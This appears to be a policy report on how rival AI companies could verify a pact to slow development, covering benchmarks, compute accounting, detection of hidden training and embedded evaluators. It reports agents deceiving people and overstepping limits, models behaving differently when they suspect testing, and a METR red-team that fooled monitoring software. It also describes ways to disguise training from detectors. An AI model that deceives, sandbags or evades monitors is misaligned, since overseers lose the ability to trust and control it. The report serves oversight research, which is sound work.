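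Small leads on the index are even less informative. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with a score of 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch also keeps changing the set of tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 new benchmarks, seven of which feed into the index. These additions improve the index, but a pact that used it would have to name a fixed version, or a member could blame a high score on the new tests.

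The choice of test can reverse a ranking. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work called Agents' Last Exam, after excluding nine tasks on which Fable had switched to a substitute model. On the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, Fable 5.2 led 65 to 62. Mynavi News gives both results. Members would need to choose the test and the tester in advance, and the AI Futures Project suggests including private benchmarks so that companies can't prepare for them.

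Keeping the questions secret doesn't help if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. This matters more for a pact that limits dangerous behaviour than for one that limits capability, although a model could also hold back on a capability test.

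Public scores leave out unreleased models. IFP notes that in August 2026, Epoch's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in AI progress. But on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, its models have improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That figure, from METR, includes unreleased models. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, which left out the newest unreleased models.

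The hidden models therefore changed the estimate by less than its margin of error. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that they still mattered. From public models alone, a reader could claim that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady rate of progress, but the internal scores make that claim hard to defend. METR cautions that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

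### System cards and required reports

A system card describes a model's abilities, its risks and the tests it has undergone. Developers normally publish one when they release a model, so system cards provide little information about models that developers withhold. Regular risk reports can provide some of that information, as Anthropic's August 2026 report did for automated research.

The public version of that report said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The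 public wording was defensible, but if a pact had set its trigger at two, rivals would have read "not yet" when Anthropic's own evidence left it unclear whether the trigger had been met.

Anthropic had also set itself an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, so a pact that waited for such a review could not have acted until nearly four months after 15 July.

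More disclosure might help rivals race as well as check on one another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, but a company with something to hide could also give it.

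Legal duties don't yet close the gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks that also apply to models in internal use. According to IFP, neither law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research, and neither would have forced OpenAI to reveal its July incident. Two federal bills from the summer of 2026 would do more:

- The FRONTIER Act would require periodic confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
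- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model, unprompted, shows that it can materially speed up or automate AI research.

A confidential report goes to the government, not to the other members of a pact. They could use it as a trigger for punishment only if an official could tell them that a company had exceeded the agreed limit.

### Prices, job advertisements and statements

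Prices might not reveal a secret shift of chips from customers to research, because efficiency gains can make up for the lost capacity. In the earlier example of compute floors, A moved 5 of its 70 customer chips into capability work. A could serve the same customers with the remaining 65 if each chip handled just under 8 percent more requests. On one of OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.2 Astra used 22 percent fewer output tokens (the small pieces of text a model writes) than its predecessor. An improvement of that size across all customers would more than make up for the 5 missing chips.

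Competition affects prices too. On 9 November, Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later, OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, 20 percent below those of the old Astra. These prices don't show how many chips either company had assigned to research.

Job advertisements can appear before the work starts, so a sudden search for engineers to run very large training jobs would be worth asking about. But a company can recruit privately or transfer its own staff, and the same engineers can work on safety or capability. If AI is doing more of the research, a company can also speed up without hiring anyone. IFP proposes that companies publish trends in both research staff and AI use. These would be more informative than advertisements, but still easy to misreport if nobody checked them.

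Public statements are the easiest sign to produce. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that when Amodei called on the industry to slow down on 12 September, METR was inside Anthropic gathering the data that showed the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. He had broken no promise, but a rival that concluded from his essay that Anthropic had slowed would have been wrong. Statements are more useful when they contain something the speaker would rather not admit. OpenAI gained little by revealing that it had shelved a model for deceptive behaviour, so that disclosure is more credible than a general assurance of caution.

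### Company clauses that react to rivals

Two companies already have policies under which a rival's conduct can change their own obligations. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 of February 2026, which dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause, does not call for a pause when the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

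OpenAI's condition is the easier one to check. Everyone can see the release, and outsiders can test whether the model helps with dangerous requests. But they can't see all of the safeguards, such as protections against theft of the model or monitoring of suspicious accounts, and they would have to agree on what "high-risk" and "comparable" mean. The condition also requires a release, so a rival could use a dangerous model internally for months without meeting it. OpenAI's response, weakening its own safeguards, is poorly suited to a pact because it would add to the danger and might not put the rival at any disadvantage.

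To verify Anthropic's condition, an observer would need to know how strong the best internal models are at Anthropic and at every serious competitor. Public scores are a poor substitute. Fable 5's one-point lead in June was within the margin of error and equaled less than four weeks of progress at the pace of 14 points a year. The median stay at the top is about seven weeks, so a company that judged its lead by public scores would rarely have to pause. If it judged by internal models instead, it would have to guess how strong its rivals' models were, and it could overestimate them to avoid pausing.

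A pact could make both conditions easier to verify. To check OpenAI's condition, the members could choose an outside laboratory in advance to test a newly released model within a fixed number of days, using a published list of dangerous tasks and required safeguards. To check Anthropic's, they could define a significant lead as a number of points on a fixed test and have the same laboratory run it on every member's internal models. The laboratory could then announce whether the lead exceeded that number without publishing anyone's score.

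## Compute, chips and electricity

A secret training run may never show up in a release or a system card, but it still needs chips, buildings and electricity. Proposals for checking AI agreements therefore rely on compute, the processing power of specialised chips, more than on any other indicator. AI also depends on data and algorithms, but a company can copy and hide those. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are easier to place under verifiable controls because they are physical objects.

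Leading models also need many chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says that training GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods covered by nuclear export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips.

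A chip count is hard to fake and can be traced to one company. But a company that is racing ahead may own the same chips as one that is keeping to the agreed pace, so the parties to a pact also need to know what the chips are being used for.

### Estimating a training run

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. To estimate the size of a training run, an observer multiplies four figures:

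number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose developer A trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick for others. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and A achieves 40 percent of that. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses

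20,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

or 62 followed by 24 zeros.

An outsider would have to guess most of these inputs. If the outsider could only narrow the number of chips to between 18,000 and 22,000, the utilisation to between 30 and 50 percent, and the duration to between 75 and 105 days, the total could be anywhere from 3.5 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^25. If the three errors are independent, they will partly cancel, leaving a combined error of about a third in either direction.

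The number format matters more. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough. If A trained in that format at the same utilisation, the central estimate would double to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. An outsider who didn't know the format couldn't tell whether A had stayed below 10^26 FLOP, a threshold in several laws.

A's own engineers can also calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token of text, so a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10^25 operations. An assessor with both sets of figures could compare them, and a large gap would need explaining.

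A pact has to specify which operations count, or a member could switch number formats and claim to have done less computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. It counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

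### Existence, use and purpose

Discussions of compute often merge three questions: how much a developer has, how much it used, and what it used it for. If a developer owns 100,000 chips, an accurate inventory establishes how much compute it has and sets an upper limit on how much it could have used, but does not show whether the chips served customers or trained a new model.

The methods that answer the later questions need more access and are less mature.

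| Way of checking | Access others need | What it helps establish | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | None, or help from the power company | How much exists | Works for large sites |
| Chip sales and registries | Sellers' records and the company's declaration | How much exists | Researchers trace sales; a full registry is only a proposal |
| Cloud providers' records | The provider's cooperation | How much a customer used | Providers already keep the records |
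| On-site inspection | Entry to data centres | How much exists, and whether it is switched off | Could start at once if companies allowed it |
| Power and network sensors | Devices inside data centres | How much ran, and partly what for | Simulations and tests on single chips |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Code, data and a computer that both sides trust | Whether the declared work is what ran | Prototypes |

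### How much compute exists

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test they cite, software classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

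An observer can use records of heavy, steady electricity demand to decide where to look, but the records don't show that a site runs AI. Data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, with 70 percent confidence.

Sales data show who owns AI chips more often than where the chips are. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the sites of only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace most of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice if its owner were actively hiding it. They stress that this detection limit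 rests on a single study of public information and that intelligence agencies may do better.

A chip registry would fill some of these gaps. Under the MIRI draft, governments would have 120 days to list the location, type and number of chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and would then update the list every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. An undeclared chip would stay hidden until an inspector or informant found it.

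Inspectors can count the chips at a declared site and install cameras to check that none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that such visits could begin immediately if companies or governments granted access. Inspectors would miss less if they came more often and could visit undeclared sites. Eventually, chips might report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. This would fail if someone extracted a chip's secret digital key and used it to answer from elsewhere.

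Inspection is very useful for a pact that forbids all training, because inspectors can confirm that a chip is switched off. But counting chips doesn't show whether a developer has moved some of them from serving customers to research, the evasion described earlier for compute floors. If A owned the equivalent of a million H100s, moving 5 percent of them would give its researchers 50,000 chips, five times as many as at the smallest site that satellites reliably find. For a pact among the largest developers, known chips are probably a more serious risk than hidden ones.

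### How much of it ran

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider has records of what the developer rented and for how long. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), providers already hold the core data that a regulator would need. The records are harder to interpret when a developer spreads its training over several providers. When a developer such as Google owns its data centres, it is also the provider, so the records are self-reported.

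An auditor could test such records by sending puzzles to randomly chosen chips, an idea Belfield takes from earlier work on monitoring training runs. A chip busy with undeclared work won't answer in time, but a missed deadline shows only that the chip was busy.

A power meter seems to offer a more independent check, because every operation costs energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a perfectly accurate meter would fail to rule out. The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed price in energy. The cost depends on the number format, on the numbers themselves, and on the chip's clock speed and voltage, and the operator controls all of these. A cheat can do the declared work as cheaply as possible, while the verifier has to allow that an honest company might have done it expensively. The difference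 pays for hidden work. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the meter can't exclude hidden work of up to

declared work × (highest − lowest energy cost of a declared operation) ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation.

Suppose A declares work that fills half of its capacity. Each declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, a range of 0.4, and a hidden operation can use as little as 0.5. A could then hide work that takes up 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 percent, of its capacity, provided the hidden work fits into the time that the declared work leaves free.

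Kimpson and colleagues measured energy use on Nvidia's A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, a verifier using the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. It is an upper limit that assumes every unknown favours the cheater at once, but even a schedule that uses the same energy as honest work could hide at least 41 percent. If the verifier can also re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions and impose further restrictions, the upper limit falls to 5.9 percent.

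Even in that best case, the meter is too imprecise for some pacts. The compute floors described earlier leave a company at most 5 percent of its chips for capability research, and the meter's remaining uncertainty is larger than that. The result also assumes that the declared work actually ran, which a meter can't confirm.

### What it was for

An electricity meter is more useful for detecting training than for measuring how many operations the chips perform. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate, exchange results and start again roughly once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Serving customers' requests doesn't produce this pattern, because the requests arrive irregularly.

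Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a detector for this rhythm in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In five-minute readings from simulated data centres, it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. An honest site produces 288 such readings a day, so reacting to each one would produce about three false alarms daily. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 percent of single readings, but pooling the readings over a day let the detector catch at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run.

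In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to produce an equally good model, which would cancel much of the benefit of cheating. But no one has yet repeated these results with a meter at a real data centre. The detector also responds to any work with a similar rhythm, and it would miss training that doesn't synchronise its chips.

Sensors on individual chips provide more information. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Using five seconds of recorded current, a classifier distinguished training, running models for users (inference) and other computing with 97 percent accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update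 at the end of each step.

The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by between 28 and 69 percent. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, even when it had not been trained on them. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, but adding a test for the parameter update raised that to at least 98 percent. The chips' built-in sensors can give similar readings without a probe, but the operator's software reports those readings and could replay old ones.

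Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag everything else, because a verifier can't anticipate every way of disguising prohibited work. In a day of recordings from one chip, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held, a single chip would cause about 250 false alarms in a quarter, and A's 20,000 chips would cause about five million. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but a pact would clearly have to combine readings from many chips before acting on them, and whoever sets the alarm threshold would have to account for this.

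Kimpson also found that the operator could sabotage the check by secretly training a model while the verifier was recording the permitted work. The detector could then learn to classify training as normal. In one test, including training in about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the threshold was enough to hide one kind of training completely, and the detector raised no alarm that might have revealed the tampering.

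Network equipment could also help detect or limit large training runs, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished model for customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for instance, 128, with fast links inside each group and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text but not the data that large training runs exchange. They think this would need only small changes to existing technology. A group could still train a small model by itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, which would give auditors raw evidence, but only about declared chips.

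The strictest check is to rerun some of the declared work. A company logs every job, and the verifier reruns a random sample and compares the results. If 5 percent of the entries are false, the chance of finding at least one false entry in 60 samples is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. If only 1 percent are false, the chance is 45 percent. The log also has to account for all the chips' working hours, since sampling can't find a job that isn't in it. Scher and Thiergart use the term "compute accounting" for showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a breach.

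Two recent prototypes address parts of this problem. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that stores digital fingerprints of intermediate results during training, so that a verifier can later repeat a small portion inside a secure processor. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) addresses a different obstacle. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so auditors have had to accept approximate matches, and a cheat can hide work within the allowed margin. Cankaya reproduced a model's output exactly, without using the same type of chip, when enough was known about the original set-up. Rivals would still need a computer that both sides trusted with secret code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

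Even repeating a computation exactly can't establish its purpose. Training is easier to distinguish from serving customers, though reinforcement learning blurs the difference because a model in training spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, which is the same computation as answering a customer. Safety research and capability research are harder to tell apart because they can be physically identical. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may use the same chips, software and amount of power as training it to write better code. To distinguish them, someone has to read the code and data and ask why the company wanted the result.

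Most of these tools are not ready to be used in an agreement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expected methods based on chips and sensors to remain open to evasion until research advanced substantially. Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. The 2026 experiments are progress towards that, but they cover only single chips and simulations.

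### The lines in laws and draft treaties

Some laws already set compute thresholds, and the MIRI researchers propose much lower ones. The last column of the table gives the number of H100s needed to reach each threshold in 90 days, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation.

| Training compute | Where the line appears | What follows | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft treaty | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 3 |
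| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI draft treaty, for further training of existing models | Ban | 32 |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft treaty | Ban | 325 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption that the model poses systemic risk, with extra duties | 3,250 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents | 32,500 |

Satellites reliably detect sites with 10,000 or more H100s, so they could help enforce a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, at least against a developer that trained at one site and wanted to finish within three months. They would be little help with lower thresholds. Larger clusters also reach any given threshold sooner, leaving less time to respond.

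To cover small sites, the MIRI draft requires monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100s. By its calculation, 16 H100s using 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilisation would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore pass the lower threshold, but reaching the upper one would be impractical. For runs between the two thresholds, a developer would have to hand over its code and data beforehand, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing.

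None of these thresholds would work well for slowing leading developers. The EU and state thresholds attach duties to large models but don't forbid building them. The treaty's ban begins at a twentieth of the compute that Belfield gives for GPT-4, a model from 2023, so it would stop the leading companies rather than slow them. Other proposals set the ban at different levels, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP among the four for which Koopmanschap and Barten list a figure.

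An agreement on the pace of AI development could instead limit the total compute each member uses to develop models in a quarter, so that a member couldn't get around the limit by splitting a large training run into small ones. But members would then have to verify what every chip was used for, whereas a limit on single runs only requires them to find the large ones.

### Why a fixed line goes out of date

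Compute is only a proxy for capability, and developers keep learning to do more with less of it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) used models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

At the central rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take an eighth as much, 1.25 × 10^25, in two years. A developer could then train it in 90 days on about 4,100 H100s instead of 32,500. Across the confidence interval, the number would range from about 1,200 to 9,900, all below the size that satellites reliably detect. If the members lowered the threshold to keep up, they would soon have to look for sites that are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other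 parts of enforcement do.

The estimate may already be out of date, because AI now does some of the research that makes training more efficient. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, which is some evidence for this, but the figure reflects everything that makes models better, including more chips.

Post-training also weakens a fixed compute threshold. This further training, often by reinforcement learning, turns a basic model into one that reasons or uses tools well. It can add much capability for a small fraction of the original compute, and a company can apply it to a model trained before a pact began. California's law counts post-training toward a model's total compute. The MIRI draft sets a separate, lower threshold for it, at 10^23 FLOP, because between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download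 many of them.

Reasoning models also perform better when they run for longer on a problem. That computation happens after training, so a threshold on training compute doesn't count it. Two models on the same side of the threshold can perform very differently, depending on how many chips their owners run them on.

In the conference version of the treaty paper, Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their upper threshold will become more capable, "potentially much more", before any treaty takes effect. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, which is much harder to observe than a large data centre. The treaty's technical head could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to it.

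A similar procedure would be weak in a pact among companies, because the member closest to the limit would have the most reason to block a change. The members could avoid this by agreeing at the start on a schedule, such as halving the limit every eight months unless they all vote to keep it. The limit would become stricter than intended if algorithms improved more slowly than that, and looser if they improved faster. After two years, the right limit could be anywhere from about a third to less than a twenty-fifth of the original.

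## Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

To tell safety research from capability research, someone has to read the code and talk to the engineers. An agreement may therefore need evaluators embedded in the companies, who would examine facts that only one company knows and report a finding to every member.

### What an evaluator would see and report

Suppose A has accepted the compute floors described earlier, so it may use at most 5 of every 100 chips for capability research, and has secretly moved 5 more from its customers. An evaluator inside A could look for the breach in four places:

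- training plans, which list the runs A intends to start;
- job logs, which record how many chips each job used and which team ran it;
- internal models, which may be stronger than the declared work would explain;
- staff, who know what a vaguely labelled job was for.

A could falsify the logs, but its engineers need accurate ones to do their work. A would therefore have to keep a second set, and more people would know about the deception.

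The evaluator could then tell the other members whether A broke the limit, what share of its chips A used for capability research (10 percent, for example), or everything it found and how sure it is. A yes or no reveals the least about A's business but works only if the pact defines a breach exactly. A number also shows how serious the breach was. A full report is the most convincing, but it reveals the most and leaves each member to decide whether A broke the pact.

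So far, evaluators have mostly published reports. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. If a pact had capped the speedup at a factor of 1.5, they could not have said whether Anthropic had exceeded it.

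Readers had to judge for themselves. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. An evaluator could more easily answer a question about conduct, such as how many chips a team used, because logs record it.

### METR's pilot at four companies

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment of several rival developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used those models (METR, *Progress Report March*, 2026). METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

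METR first examined what the agents could do, using six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

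To test Anthropic's safeguards, a METR researcher worked inside the company for several weeks and played the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the plan almost immediately if it had monitored the researcher's notes, but it didn't. METR concluded that the most advanced models would find it very hard to defeat the software in the same way, because they had to reason in writing to solve hard tasks.

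METR judged that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to stop it. METR expected this to change within months.

METR could not check everything it relied on. The companies supplied the information about their monitoring and internal use of agents, and they chose which private incidents to report. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained models to produce reasoning that looked legible. If a company had concealed a model or an incident, METR might not have noticed.

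The pilot showed that four competitors would let the same outsider examine their internal models, though it did not test compliance with a speed limit. METR argues that evaluators should assess each company periodically instead of each model at release. A pact would need the same approach, since a company can race without releasing anything.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since September

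A month after Amodei's commitment, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. Altman had promised the same kind of access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
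| Anthropic: SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Limited to that question |
| Anthropic: Accenture's AI business, Faculty | Model tests, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could work against their developer unnoticed | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and staff |
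| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and correct training | "Deep access", which neither company has defined |

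Outside evaluators' rights to publish differ as much as their access. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, explains that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, which has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, needs approval to publish.

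Anthropic withholds customer data and details of model architecture from METR, and both could matter in a pact. An evaluator would struggle to confirm that the customers are real without customer data, and this confirmation is essential to enforcing compute floors. It may also be unable to check the size of a training run against the size of the model without details of the architecture.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A company that was secretly racing would probably keep its best model internal, so these terms would prevent an evaluator from publishing the results that rivals needed.

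Apollo can freely interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under another condition, quoted in the thezvi blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so.

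Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's pledge.

A more basic problem for a pact is that OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards. OpenAI could cooperate fully with all four organisations and still race, because it has not asked any of them to measure how fast it is developing AI.

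The teams are also small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The investigation of OpenAI's July incident supports his point. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers later said that the agents' results often missed key details or were wrong. A small team would do better with a narrow question about compute, which it could answer by checking a random sample of jobs.

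### Auditors, whistleblowers and self-reports

| Source | What it could reveal | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded nonprofit | Diverted chips, hidden models and mislabelled research, if its agreement covers them | Usually its own donors, though the company may supply compute and offices |
| Embedded commercial firm | The same | The company |
| External auditor | Whether safety controls work and whether the company repairs faults | The company |
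| Whistleblower | Deliberate concealment, even from evaluators | Nobody, and the employee may lose a job |
| Self-report | What the company chooses to admit | The company |

The White House accord and Illinois's AI law both rely on external auditors. The accord is nonbinding, so only the state law can make an audit a legal duty.

Whistleblowers are useful because a company needs staff to race in secret, and any of them could report it. Suppose 50 employees know that the company is cheating, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given quarter. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. If only 10 employees know, the chance falls to about 18 percent. A company could therefore reduce the risk of a report by letting fewer people know, which becomes easier as AI does more of the research.

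The law offers little protection for this kind of disclosure. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the authorities. Breaking a private pact would not by itself count as either. A pact could instead require every company to let employees speak to its evaluator in confidence. METR asked developers for private staff interviews in October, but Apollo's terms at OpenAI make a confidential approach difficult for anyone not on the approved list.

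Self-reports are easy to produce and can arrive quickly. Anthropic's August risk report shows their limits, because the public version was worded more definitely than the private one. Self-reports are more valuable when an evaluator can compare them with internal records, as METR did with that report. Lying is riskier for a company that knows an evaluator will make this comparison.

### When the company chooses and pays

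An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason not to report bad news. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture has many other clients, so it may not depend on Anthropic, but it still has business to lose. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

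Refusing payment removes only part of the problem, because evaluators such as METR and Transluce still need a company's permission to work inside it. METR took no money for its study of Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. Transluce will take no payment from OpenAI.

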